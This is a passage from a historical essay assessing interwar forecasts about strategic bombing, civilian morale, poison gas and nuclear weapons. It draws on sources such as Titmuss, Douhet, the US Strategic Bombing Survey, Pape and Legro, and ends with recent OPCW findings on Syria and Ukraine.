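A better defence of the pessimists is that the attack they expected never came. *Public Panic and Morale*, by Jones, Woolven and colleagues, attributes civilian resilience partly to the Germans' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area. Nobody knows how Londoners would have behaved under 600 tons of bombs a day. But some forecasts did not depend on the scale of attack. In September 1938 the medical director of one London clinic wrongly predicted that a flood of neurosis was certain immediately after the first air raid, if not on the declaration of war.

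### Too many coffins and too few blankets

By contrast, Titmuss concludes, the planners underestimated how much damage each ton of bombs would do to houses. A government committee expected a year of heavy air attack to destroy at least 500,000 houses and substantially damage another one to two million. By May 1944, before the first flying bombs arrived, the Germans had destroyed about 175,000, made another 201,000 temporarily uninhabitable and damaged about three million less seriously, though this last figure counts some houses more than once. They did this with a much lighter attack than the committee had expected. In London and other large cities, a ton of high explosive wrecked about ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80.

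By the end of June 1941, raids had killed about 41,900 people, according to an official answer in Hansard (1941), the record of Parliament. They had also caused about 2,250,000 cases of homelessness, more than fifty for every death. These lasted from a day to more than a month.

Titmuss's chapter *The Challenge of London's Homeless* describes how little was ready for people bombed out of their homes. The government had made the local authorities that ran poor relief responsible for caring for them, and expected most to make their own arrangements within hours. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms in April 1939, but for nearly the first five months of the war the Treasury would not let it lend blankets to emergency rest centres. Some officials worried that blankets would tempt people to stay too long. Nineteen days into the Blitz, 25,000 people were living in London's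 rest centres, about a third of them because of real or imagined unexploded bombs. At a school in Stepney, 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories.

Officials expected hundreds of thousands of dead and crowds of terrified survivors, so they gave little thought to people who would be alive and calm but have nowhere to sleep.

### Was it right to prepare for the worst?

Titmuss is fairly forgiving, arguing that ministers had a duty to consider the worst case and that nobody in the 1930s could have known when or how heavily Germany would attack. He explains the low death toll partly by the government's measures to protect civilians. He also blames the overestimate on uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on high explosives and an exaggerated idea of German strength.

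Shelters saved lives. The Ministry of Home Security studied several south London boroughs after raids in December 1940 and found that about half of the people with a shelter within easy reach had used it. It estimated that deaths and serious injuries from 250-kilogram bombs would have halved if everyone had done so. Taken at face value, this means that people in shelters ran about a third of the risk of those outside, and that casualties would have been about 50% higher if nobody had taken shelter. Evacuation also helped, since casualties per head in the outer boroughs of inner London were about a third of those in the centre.

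Together these measures might have halved casualties. The estimate of fifty casualties per ton was about three times the real rate in cities, and it came from the raids of 1917–18, when hundreds of thousands of people also took shelter. The change from day to night raids explains little, because the estimate was already based on night raids. So the forecast was partly self-defeating, but it would have been far too high even if the government had done nothing.

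Preparing for the worst made sense for hospital beds, since having too many does less harm than having too few, but it did not justify using one number for everything. Although the Air Staff's planners knew that their figures were speculative, Titmuss says that possibilities came to be accepted as facts as other departments used them. Nobody seems to have given a most likely figure alongside the worst case. The planners also did not prepare for the worst in housing, where a bad outcome was much more likely.

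The government could also have done more research, but it was unwilling to pay for work on the effects of high-explosive bombs until the mid-1930s. In June 1940 the scientists J.D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data to forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government publication of 1947 claimed that the raid of November 1940 had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the bombs the forecast had assumed, so each bomb caused about twice the damage and casualties predicted. The forecast was still much closer than the multiplier of fifty, but it also left out the homeless.

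### What the forecast did at Munich

In September 1938 Hitler threatened war unless Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking borderland. Britain prepared for immediate bombing. Newspapers quoted in Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 September 1938* reported that Cardiff planned nine miles of trenches, enough to hold 24,000 people, and that schools in Bolton closed so that officials could fit gas masks there. At the end of the month the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed at Munich that Germany could have the territory.

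General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, had sent the Cabinet a secret note on 20 September. He concluded that air attack was Britain's greatest danger and Germany's only chance of a quick victory (The National Archives, *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*). Britain could greatly improve its defences with time, so he thought that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. Ismay accepted that taking over Czechoslovakia would probably let Germany field stronger land forces against Britain and France. His argument for waiting therefore depended on air attack being the greater danger.

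History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* describes simple fear of bombing as an important and neglected reason for appeasing Germany. Churchill, who opposed the Munich agreement, later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful scenes of slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. The casualty estimates must have made such scenes easier to imagine, although the psychiatrists' report reached the Ministry of Health only on 11 October, too late to influence the decision.

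However, Britain had a reason to delay war that did not depend on the multiplier. In a report on the crisis, quoted in Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, the Air Ministry admitted that home defences had not been highly prepared. Britain used the next two years to build up the fighters and radar that defended it in 1940, partly because it feared bombing. A Cabinet that expected 25,000 deaths might still have chosen to wait, but it would have had more reason to ask whether the extra time was worth what Germany stood to gain from Czechoslovakia.

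## Did bombing decide wars as airpower theorists predicted?

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or transport rather than its forces in the field. British officials in the 1930s feared that it might cause their country to collapse. The Italian general Giulio Douhet had gone further, arguing that it would win wars by itself within days, leaving armies and navies with little to do.

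### Douhet's argument

In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) shared Bloch's view that modern firepower favoured the defence on land, but he expected aircraft to reverse this advantage. He reasoned that bombers can strike anywhere within range, so a country with twenty places to protect would need twenty defending forces, each as strong as the entire attacking force. He also thought anti-aircraft guns hit planes only by chance. He thought it better to destroy the enemy's aircraft at their bases and factories. This would give the attacker "command of the air", the ability to fly while preventing the enemy from flying, which Douhet considered both necessary and sufficient for national defence.

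He calculated what bombs could do by assuming that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Destroying a circle 500 metres across, which has 100 times that area, would take 10 tons, or 20 tons with the metal casings, which ten bombers could carry. A fleet of 1,000 bombers, with half flying each day, could therefore destroy 50 such circles a day with 1,000 tons of bombs.

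The calculation works only if every bomb lands inside the circle and no two bombs damage the same ground. If all the bombs land inside but fall at random, about 37% of the circle is left undamaged. Douhet's own example also gave him reason to doubt the calculation. Austro-Hungarian aircraft dropped about 75 tons of bombs on the Italian town of Treviso between 1916 and 1918, killing 30 civilians and wounding 50, or roughly one casualty per ton. Douhet argued that the same tonnage in a single day would have destroyed the town, because nobody would have had time to put out the fires or leave.

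He expected civilians to give in before their cities were destroyed. After two days of attacks on dozens of cities, he thought, people would flee to the countryside and then "rise up and demand an end to the war", before their army and navy had mobilised. He therefore argued that governments should shrink their land and sea forces as their air forces grew.

Pixley (2005), in *False Gospel for Airpower Strategy*, defends Douhet against some of his admirers by noting that he wrote for Italy, which is shielded by mountains, and did not think his theory applied to the United States. That is a fair limit on his claims, but Douhet also discussed bombing London and Paris and asked how long France would last against a German air force of the kind he proposed, so the war in Europe was a reasonable test of his theory.

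### The American version

Billy Mitchell, an American general who had commanded air units in France in 1918, was best known for claiming that aircraft had made the battleship obsolete. He said that the price of one battleship would buy a thousand bombers. In July 1921 Mitchell's bombers sank the Ostfriesland, a captured German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. The ship was at anchor, with no crew to fire back or repair damage, so the test proved only that bombs could sink a battleship. A joint army and navy board concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet.

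In the 1930s, instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School developed a theory of strategic bombing that called for less destruction than Douhet's. They reasoned that a modern economy depends on a few industries that supply all the others, so accurate attacks on those industries could stop the economy without wrecking every city. The theory required good intelligence about the economy, accurate bombing in daylight, and bombers that could fight their way to the target without escorts. In August 1941, four former instructors wrote an American air war plan, AWPD-1, with 154 targets, 50 of them in the electric power system. They hoped that six months of attacks at full strength might make an invasion of Germany unnecessary.

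### Could the bombers get through?

Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), whose summary reports first appeared in 1945 and 1946. Civilians directed its staff of more than a thousand, and its teams followed the Allied armies into Germany to collect factory records and question officials. Although it was an official study of an American campaign, its findings often embarrassed the air force.

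Douhet argued that slower planes with heavy guns, flying in formation, could always fight off fast fighters. The Americans relied on the same idea when they attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943. On 17 August they lost 36 of 200 bombers there, and on 14 October they lost 62 of 228, with another 138 damaged. They then stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts.

Such losses matter because the same aircraft fly many missions in a bombing campaign. Brodie (1954) writes in *Some Notes on the Evolution of Air Doctrine* that losing even 5 to 10% of a force on each mission could be serious. At a 5% loss rate, a bomber has a 28% chance of surviving 25 missions, and at 10% it has a 7% chance. The Italian admiral Giuseppe Fioravanzo had warned Douhet that wear and tear could gradually ruin an air force that started strong. Pixley considers this a weak point that Douhet brushed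 aside.

The Americans solved the problem with long-range fighters, especially the P-51 Mustang, which arrived in December 1943. Early in 1944 their commanders told the escorts to seek out German fighters as well as protect the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. Pilots' claims tend to be too high, but German generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational planes in France to oppose the Normandy landings in June.

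This was command of the air, but the Allies did not win it the way Douhet had recommended. He had said it was easier to destroy "nests and eggs on the ground" than to hunt birds in the air. The Allies hit every known aircraft factory in Germany in early 1944, yet Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. It ran short of trained pilots and fuel rather than aircraft. Douhet's method worked better for Japan, which in December 1941 took only days to eliminate most Allied air power in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, mainly by destroying aircraft on the ground.

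### What happened to German industry

German arms output rose during most of the bombing. On an index that sets the average for January and February 1942 at 100, it averaged 222 in 1943 and peaked at 322 in July 1944. Output might have risen faster without the bombing, since Germany had started the war with idle machinery and many factories on a single shift. The index also fell from 252 in May 1943 to 222 in December, while the Royal Air Force (RAF) was attacking the Ruhr, Hamburg and Berlin. The Survey thought that the RAF's city raids before autumn 1944 had not substantially affected war production, but this may understate their effect.

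The choice of target made a large difference, as these figures from the Survey show:

| Target | What happened to output or traffic | Effect on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, from August 1943 | Schweinfurt fell to 35% of its earlier output in September, but had recovered by autumn 1944 | None that the Survey could measure |
| Aircraft factories, from summer 1943 | Deliveries fell in late 1943, then rose to a peak in September 1944 | Delayed production |
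| Synthetic oil plants, from May 1944 | Aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September | Grounded aircraft, cut pilot training and stranded tanks |
| Railways and canals, mainly from September 1944 | Weekly railway wagon loadings fell from 900,000 in August to 214,000 in March 1945 | Stopped coal and parts from reaching factories |

The Germans could make up for lost ball bearings by using up stocks, redesigning equipment and moving machine tools, which usually survived when a factory's roof collapsed. They could not easily split a synthetic oil plant among smaller sites, and they had little oil in reserve. But the Allies had to attack each plant more than once. Several thousand workers got Leuna, the largest plant, partly running again about ten days after the first raid. The Allies attacked it 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, and held it to an average of 9% of capacity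 until the end of the war.

The American theorists were therefore right that some industries support all the others, but they underestimated how hard it would be to find and hit them. Only about 20% of the bombs the Americans aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. At that accuracy, Douhet's 20 tons would have covered at most about 13% of the circle. The planners also dropped electric power as a priority, partly because they believed Germany could switch supplies between regions. The Survey found that it could not, and that destroying 95 power stations would have cut the country's generating capacity by over half. The 1941 plan may have been better on this point than the campaign that followed, but nobody tested it.

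The Survey called Allied air power decisive in Western Europe and judged that Germany would have had to stop fighting within a few months even without an invasion of its territory. Meilinger (2011), in *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, also emphasises the collapse of the German economy, and calculates that heavy bombers took only 5% of American arms spending. That figure excludes escorts, fuel, airfields and crews. Britain and the United States also each lost about 79,000 men in air action. Brodie calls the evidence that bombing made a critical contribution "fairly equivocal". Soviet troops, for instance, captured the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and the fighting on land used up the fuel and ammunition that bombing made scarce.

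These assessments are closer than they look. "Air power" in the Survey's verdict includes the planes that hunted submarines and supported the armies, and the German economy broke down only in the last winter of a war that had begun in 1939. Bombing helped to win the war, but Douhet had predicted victory in days. At his rate, ten days of bombing would have taken 10,000 tons. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), the Allies dropped 1,360,000 tons inside Germany, 136 times as much. Douhet's tonnage included poison gas, which nobody dropped. That explains some of the difference, but he had assumed unconditionally that gas would be used.

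### Bombed Germans wanted peace but kept working

Bombing killed at least 305,000 German civilians and made about 7.5 million people homeless. In July and August 1943 the RAF burned down a large part of Hamburg. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like it might end the war quickly, but Germany fought on for another 21 months.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) rests mainly on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in June and July 1945. The towns ranged from unbombed places to cities hit with almost 50,000 tons of bombs. Interviewers asked one group directly about air raids. They asked another group about the war in general and raised bombing only near the end, to avoid suggesting answers. The researchers compared people from towns with different amounts of bombing.

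When asked what had been hardest for civilians, 91% of respondents named bombing before the interviewer had mentioned it. A majority had at some point wanted to stop fighting the war. But morale was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of the same size that were bombed much less. The biggest drop in morale was between towns with no bombing and towns with a little. The Survey suggested this was because the heaviest raids made people apathetic and easier to control, and because those with the lowest morale tended to leave.

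The Germans the Survey interviewed were talking to their conquerors within weeks of losing the war, and had reasons to say they had wanted to stop. The comparison between towns is more convincing because that bias should affect all of them, though it can't fully correct for who had moved away. Factory records also support the Survey's main finding about behaviour, that most people kept going to work. The Survey thought Germans would have voted to end the war if they could, but they had no vote and the Gestapo was arresting dissenters. Douhet was right that bombing would make people want peace, but he wrongly assumed they could make their government agree to it.

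Events in Italy, the country Douhet was writing for, came closer to his prediction. The Allies first bombed Rome on 19 July 1943, and Mussolini fell six days later. But the Allies had also landed in Sicily on 10 July, and Mussolini's own colleagues and the king removed him, without a popular uprising.

### Why did Japan surrender?

Japan surrendered in August 1945 before any invasion of its home islands, where it still had about two million troops and 9,000 planes. This makes it the strongest example of victory by bombing. American bombers had burned most of its large cities, and atomic bombs had destroyed much of Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. But submarines, aircraft and mines had also cut off its imports, and the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan the same day Nagasaki was bombed.

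People have drawn at least four different conclusions from this:

- The atomic bombs caused the surrender. They came days before it, and the prime minister used the fear of more to bring the emperor into the decision.
- Soviet entry caused it. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives this more weight than the bombs, because Japan's leaders had been hoping that Moscow would mediate a better peace.
- Conventional air attack would have been enough. The Survey believed that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or a planned invasion.
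- Japan had already lost. Brodie argues that its naval chiefs knew this before the main bombing campaign began, and that bombing persuaded the government to admit it.

The Survey's claim is the hardest to accept as stated, because it is about something that did not happen and relies heavily on what Japanese leaders said after surrendering. The Survey's own account shows how reluctant they were to surrender. The six men on the Supreme War Direction Council had to agree on terms, but they split three against three over the Allied demands. They were still split after both atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, until the emperor sided with those who wanted to accept. The bombs and the Soviet attack all came within four days, so it is impossible to measure how much each contributed to the surrender.

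The bombing had some influence. A Japanese general told the Survey that even an army that repelled an invasion could no longer protect the people from extermination. This is close to Douhet's reasoning, except that the pressure worked through leaders. Just before the surrender, 68% of Japanese civilians thought Japan could not win, yet the Survey believed most would have gone on if the emperor had told them to.

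None of the four explanations supports Douhet's view of armies and navies. The main bombing campaign flew from the Mariana Islands, which American soldiers and marines had captured with the navy's help. By 1945 the blockade had left many of the refineries that the bombers hit with no oil to refine. The Survey described Japan's economy as "being destroyed twice over".

### Command of the air and the end of the battleship

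The theorists did much better on two other forecasts. Douhet had called command of the air necessary and sufficient for victory. It came close to being necessary for large conventional operations. The Survey found that every major operation in the Pacific had depended on it, and in 1941–42 Japan used local control of the air to take the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies with fewer than 15,000 of its soldiers killed. The United States later found in Vietnam that command of the air was not sufficient.

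Mitchell was right about the battleship, but he was early, and many naval officers went on doubting him for twenty years. The programme for the US Army–Navy football game of 29 November 1941 carried a photograph of the battleship Arizona, with a caption saying that bombs had not yet sunk a battleship. Japanese aircraft sank the Arizona at Pearl Harbor eight days later. The ships there were at anchor and unprepared, so sceptics could still discount the attack. Two days later, Japanese aircraft caught the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse at sea without air cover. Both ships manoeuvred and fired back, but the Japanese sank them for the loss of four planes.

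Navies stopped building their fleets around battleships and built them around aircraft carriers instead, though battleships kept some uses, such as shelling beaches and protecting other ships with anti-aircraft guns. Pixley notes that Douhet had opposed carriers, so he foresaw the decline of the battle fleet but not what would replace it.

### Has bombing forced governments to give in since?

After 1945, governments often bombed opponents to make them accept terms. The political scientist Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compares 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and distinguishes two main ways bombing might work. Punishment hurts civilians until their government gives in, as Douhet proposed. Denial ruins the opponent's military strategy, so that fighting on can't achieve anything. For each campaign, Pape judged how vulnerable the target's civilians and military strategy were to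 bombing, and whether the target conceded. He counted a campaign as a success only if the target gave in while it could still resist, so Germany's defeat in 1945 counts as a failure of coercion.

Pape concluded that when conventional bombing works, it works by denial, and that punishing civilians hardly ever works. His clearest comparison is between two periods of the Vietnam War. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed while the communists were fighting mainly as guerrillas and needed few supplies. In 1972 North Vietnam launched a conventional offensive with tanks and artillery, which gave American bombers important targets, and it accepted a settlement the following January. But the terms left its troops in the South, and it won the war in 1975, so the settlement was at best a limited success for the United States.

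Pape attributes Japan's surrender to military vulnerability, including the blockade and the Soviet attack, and gives the bombing of cities little weight. Someone who believed that the atomic bombs or the fire raids were decisive would count the same surrender as a success for punishment. Because the set contains few successes, the way Japan is classified matters to the overall result.

Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argue in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate* (2000) that it makes little sense to ask whether bombing can coerce alone, or to record each case simply as a success or a failure, because bombing nearly always accompanies other pressures. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter's statistical study of cases up to 1999, *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), supports Pape's main result. It found that bombing was more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, and that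 civilian vulnerability made no detectable difference.

A study of bombing campaigns also leaves out threats that worked before any bombs fell. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czech president, Emil Hácha, signed his country over to Germany that night. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered a few hours after German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany had threatened to do the same to Utrecht. These two cases come closest to the quick surrenders that Douhet predicted, but in both, German troops were already in the country or crossing its border.

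## Why did poison gas not dominate the next great war?

Douhet assumed that bombers would drop gas as well as explosives. Both sides had used gas for most of the First World War, and many experts in the 1920s expected more of it in the next war. Yet the European powers had large stocks of gas during the Second World War and hardly ever used them.

### What gas did in 1915–18

Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German General Staff, hoped that gas would end the stalemate in the trenches. He later explained that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against trenches (quoted in Mattox, *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, 2020). He also liked gas because making it would not overload German industry. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it over French and Canadian positions. Many of the French colonial troops ran,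 leaving a wide gap in the line.

The Germans could not exploit the gap the gas had opened. In *Callinicus*, a short book defending chemical warfare, Haldane (1925) blamed their lack of reserves, which were in Poland, and masks too poor for the infantry to follow the cloud closely. A 1936 U.S. Naval Institute article adds that German commanders had doubted the gas would work and were surprised when it did. The article puts the dead at 5,000, an old figure that is probably several times too high.

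Defences against gas improved quickly. Within two weeks of the first chlorine attack, the Allied armies had cotton pads soaked in protective chemicals. In July 1915 British intelligence learned that Germany was preparing a second gas, phosgene, and the British army issued better hoods before the heavy phosgene attack that December. Both armies had proper masks by 1916. In July 1917 the Germans introduced a smoke meant to get through masks and make men sneeze until they pulled them off, but the British had added a filter against it a few weeks earlier.

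Mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in 1917, was harder to defend against because it blisters the skin. But it stays on the ground for days, so an army that used it to drive the enemy out could not then move in.

Mattox puts gas casualties in the First World War at about 1.29 million, about 93% of whom survived, which implies roughly 90,000 deaths. The war killed nine or ten million soldiers and wounded about twenty million, so gas caused around 4% of casualties and 1% of deaths.

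### Two forecasts about the next war

According to *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*, Fuller, Liddell Hart and Douhet all considered gas a decisive weapon against civilians. Fuller and Liddell Hart had disabling gases in mind, while Douhet expected gas to kill.

Haldane, a biochemist who had tested masks in 1915 by breathing chlorine, thought that some of the fear of gas came from bad arithmetic. In one calculation of how easily aircraft could poison London, somebody had misplaced a decimal point and used a cube ten metres wide instead of one metre wide. The larger cube has a thousand times the volume, so ten aeroplanes appeared to be enough for a task that needed 10,000.

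Haldane based a better estimate on the Cambrai area in March 1918, where the Germans fired 150,000 mustard gas shells over a few nights into about 20 square miles, roughly the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties, or one for every 33 shells, and killed 50 men. Haldane guessed that casualties in central London would be ten times higher if everyone had a mask. At the same death rate, that would be 45,000 casualties and 500 deaths. He thought the same number of explosive shells would kill tens of thousands, because explosives bring houses down on people, whereas a closed upstairs room keeps out most gas. Civilians, unlike soldiers, can also leave a contaminated district. He still wanted the government to consider giving Londoners masks, because he expected a gas attack to cause panic.

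Haldane also argued that gas was humane. By his figures, mustard gas killed one in 40 of the 150,000 British soldiers it put out of action and left one in 200 permanently unfit, while shells killed one in three. However, the mustard gas figures come largely from soldiers with masks, and he put the death rate from the gas clouds of 1915 at one in four or more. Mattox objects that death rates leave out suffering, and notes that soldiers who were used to seeing shells kill their friends reacted to gas with rage.

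Haldane's forecast for the battlefield was more ambitious. An army would spray mustard gas over an area perhaps thirty miles long and ten deep, then wait two days for blisters to develop. It would then stop gassing the nearest two or three miles and send in airtight tanks, followed by masked infantry with a natural resistance to the gas. He thought an army could advance two or three miles a day this way, and that wars would become shorter and less deadly. He proposed Black soldiers for the infantry and expected Indians to be nearly as resistant. His evidence for these claims about whole races was weak, consisting of one set of American tests and an analogy with sunburn.

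No army fought this way in the next war, so the battlefield forecast was wrong. Haldane did better on explosives and incendiaries. He warned that ten or twenty times as many bombers as had ever attacked London at once could start more fires than the fire brigades could handle, which is roughly what the RAF did to Hamburg in 1943. But in the same book he thought people would be taking holidays on the moon before anyone learned to use the energy inside the atom, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima twenty years later.

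### Everyone prepared for a gas war

Fritz Haber, the chemist who had organised the attack at Ypres, said on receiving his Nobel Prize that no future military would be able to ignore poison gas. He was right about that. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of chemical weapons, and Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 to respect the ban, but both prepared for the other to break it. The British government issued masks to civilians, and both countries held vast stocks of gas, according to *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happened)* (The National Interest, 2017). *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) quotes a British review of 1939, which concluded that chemical troops would be used more in a future war than in the last one.

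In April 1942 a contributor to The New Republic predicted that a gas offensive would come "very soon", with massed aircraft dropping tons of gas by surprise. He knew that Germany's "smoke troops" were really chemical units, and he gave a good reason why Germany had not yet used gas, which would have slowed its own army's advance. But he also argued that nobody had ever given up a successful weapon before it stopped working. As evidence that gas had been successful, he said it had caused about a quarter of all casualties in the First World War. That was roughly true of the American army, which entered the fighting after mustard gas was introduced, but not of the war as a whole.

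The Naval Institute's article had similarly argued that people could be expected to go on using gas, since they had denounced the musket as cowardly and then adopted it. Looking at earlier weapons is a sensible way to forecast, but a mask protects a soldier from most gases much better than armour protected soldiers from muskets.

Several incidents could have started a gas war in Europe, and Legro describes how each side played them down:

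- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo, killing or injuring several Germans. The German general Franz Halder stopped his own foreign ministry from using this as propaganda.
- In summer 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the Germans decided that the evidence was too weak to act on.
- In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored the news, and when they could no longer keep it secret they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

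Germany also used gas to murder millions of people, most of them Jews, in its extermination camps. This was the killing of prisoners rather than combat, and no forecast of gas warfare covered it.

### Why did neither side use it?

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, says that it significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japan's use of gas in China, because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India. But both sides could retaliate in the First World War, and they kept using gas for more than three years. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, ask why governments would fear retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, since fear of firebombs did not stop them from bombing cities. They add that the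 United States never used gas on Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, although it would have worked very well there and Japan could not threaten a reply. Their claim about Japan is too strong, since Japan had gas and could have used it on American soldiers or Chinese civilians.

Gas was also a poor weapon against armies that had masks. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on a history blog, argues that modern armies gave it up because it does not suit the way they fight. This fits Germany's campaigns of 1939–41 well. They depended on speed, and gas would have clogged supply lines and contaminated the ground ahead. It fits armies in retreat less well. The New Republic's contributor could not see why the Soviet army had not left belts of mustard gas behind it in 1941, and Germany could have done the same from 1943. After trials in December 1939, British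 officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value".

Legro's own explanation is military culture, meaning what each armed service believed about the right way to fight. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted to limit the use of gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, but only the limit on gas survived. Legro argues that gas suited neither country's armed forces. British regiments disliked a technical weapon that brought civilian chemists into their affairs, the RAF preferred explosives and incendiaries, and German officers believed in rapid manoeuvre. When German aircraft accidentally bombed London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, but after the accidental gas release at Bari it helped to hide the incident. The comparison is useful, but fear of retaliation would also have led officers to hush up incidents, and Legro thinks Halder acted partly from this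 fear. The dislike of gas also came partly from its disappointing results in 1915–18, so culture is hard to separate from military value.

Price and Tannenwald emphasise a taboo against gas. They argue that moral and legal opposition kept armies from making it a normal weapon between the wars, which is one reason armies were poorly prepared to use it in 1939. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, most of whom were willing to use gas but accepted the rule against using it first. Up to 91% supported using it against Japan, including 67% who supported it only as retaliation and 24% who wanted the United States to use it first.

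The choices of individual leaders explain American restraint better than British or German restraint. War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?* quotes President Roosevelt's promise that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did. Churchill, who had complained in 1919 of "squeamishness about the use of gas", asked his staff in July 1944 to study using it against Germany. The chiefs of staff objected that explosives and incendiaries were known to work. Legro cites a suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, British and German commanders were more reluctant to use gas than Churchill and Hitler were.

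### Gas against people who could not reply

Governments did use gas elsewhere. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1936. Japan used it in China, whose government had counted more than 800 attacks by early 1942. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq killed thousands of people with it during its war with Iran in the 1980s. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government used it repeatedly during the civil war that began in 2011.

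The victims in these wars mostly had no gas to retaliate with, and many had no masks. This supports both the retaliation and the military value explanations, but it can't show which mattered more, because both predict attacks on the same people. The taboo also could not restrain a determined government, since Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol before it used gas in Ethiopia.

The taboo does help explain why gas was not used more often against weak opponents. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which one side did not use gas although it had no reason to fear gas in return, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and France's wars in Indochina and Algeria. Price adds in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that governments that did use gas refused to admit it, which helped confirm that its use was abnormal. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that a gas attack in Syria that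 year moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

For Europe in 1939–45, the best explanation is probably that masks had removed most of the advantage of using gas, while the risk of retaliation remained, so commanders who already disliked gas had little reason to press for its use.

Gas has a poor record of deciding wars, even against people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in conquering Ethiopia, but also had far more aircraft and artillery. Japan used gas in China but never defeated it, Iraq used gas against Iran in a war that neither side won, and Assad used gas in Syria's civil war but lost power in December 2024.

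### Chemical weapons in 2026

In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons entirely. By the following year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stocks. Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad continued to use chemical weapons.

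Syria had hidden much of its chemical weapons programme. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), from March, more than 100 sites may have been involved, and inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had found in Syria's declarations. In January, investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that one of Assad's helicopters had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. The new Syrian government has been more cooperative. Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).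 However, Koblentz warns that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

The treaty is also under strain in Ukraine, where laboratories working for the OPCW have found CS, a tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield. OPCW (2025) explains that the treaty bans the use of riot control agents like CS as a method of warfare. Ukraine (2026) accuses Russia of more than 12,500 attacks with hazardous chemicals. Germany (2026) gives the same number and says that Russia has also used chloropicrin, a lung irritant used in the First World War. The OPCW has not said who was responsible, because the only system its members have set up for identifying attackers covers Syria. It notes that allegations against both sides are growing.

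According to Ukraine, Russian drones often drop the gas grenades to force soldiers out of their positions. The gas supports other weapons, which can hit the soldiers once they leave cover. Haldane described a more successful use of tear gas in the Argonne in 1915, when German troops captured about 2,400 temporarily blinded Frenchmen who had no goggles.

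## Did nuclear weapons make war between great powers obsolete?

Before 1939, some eminent physicists shared Haldane's view that the energy inside the atom was out of reach, and thought the idea of atomic weapons absurd. The best forecast of them came from a novelist. After Hiroshima everyone knew that the weapon worked, so forecasters had to guess what governments would do with it, and some concluded that great powers could no longer fight each other. The great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. This forecast has a much better record than similar ones about machine guns or tanks, but it is hard to tell whether the bomb is what prevented such a war.

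### Who saw the bomb coming?

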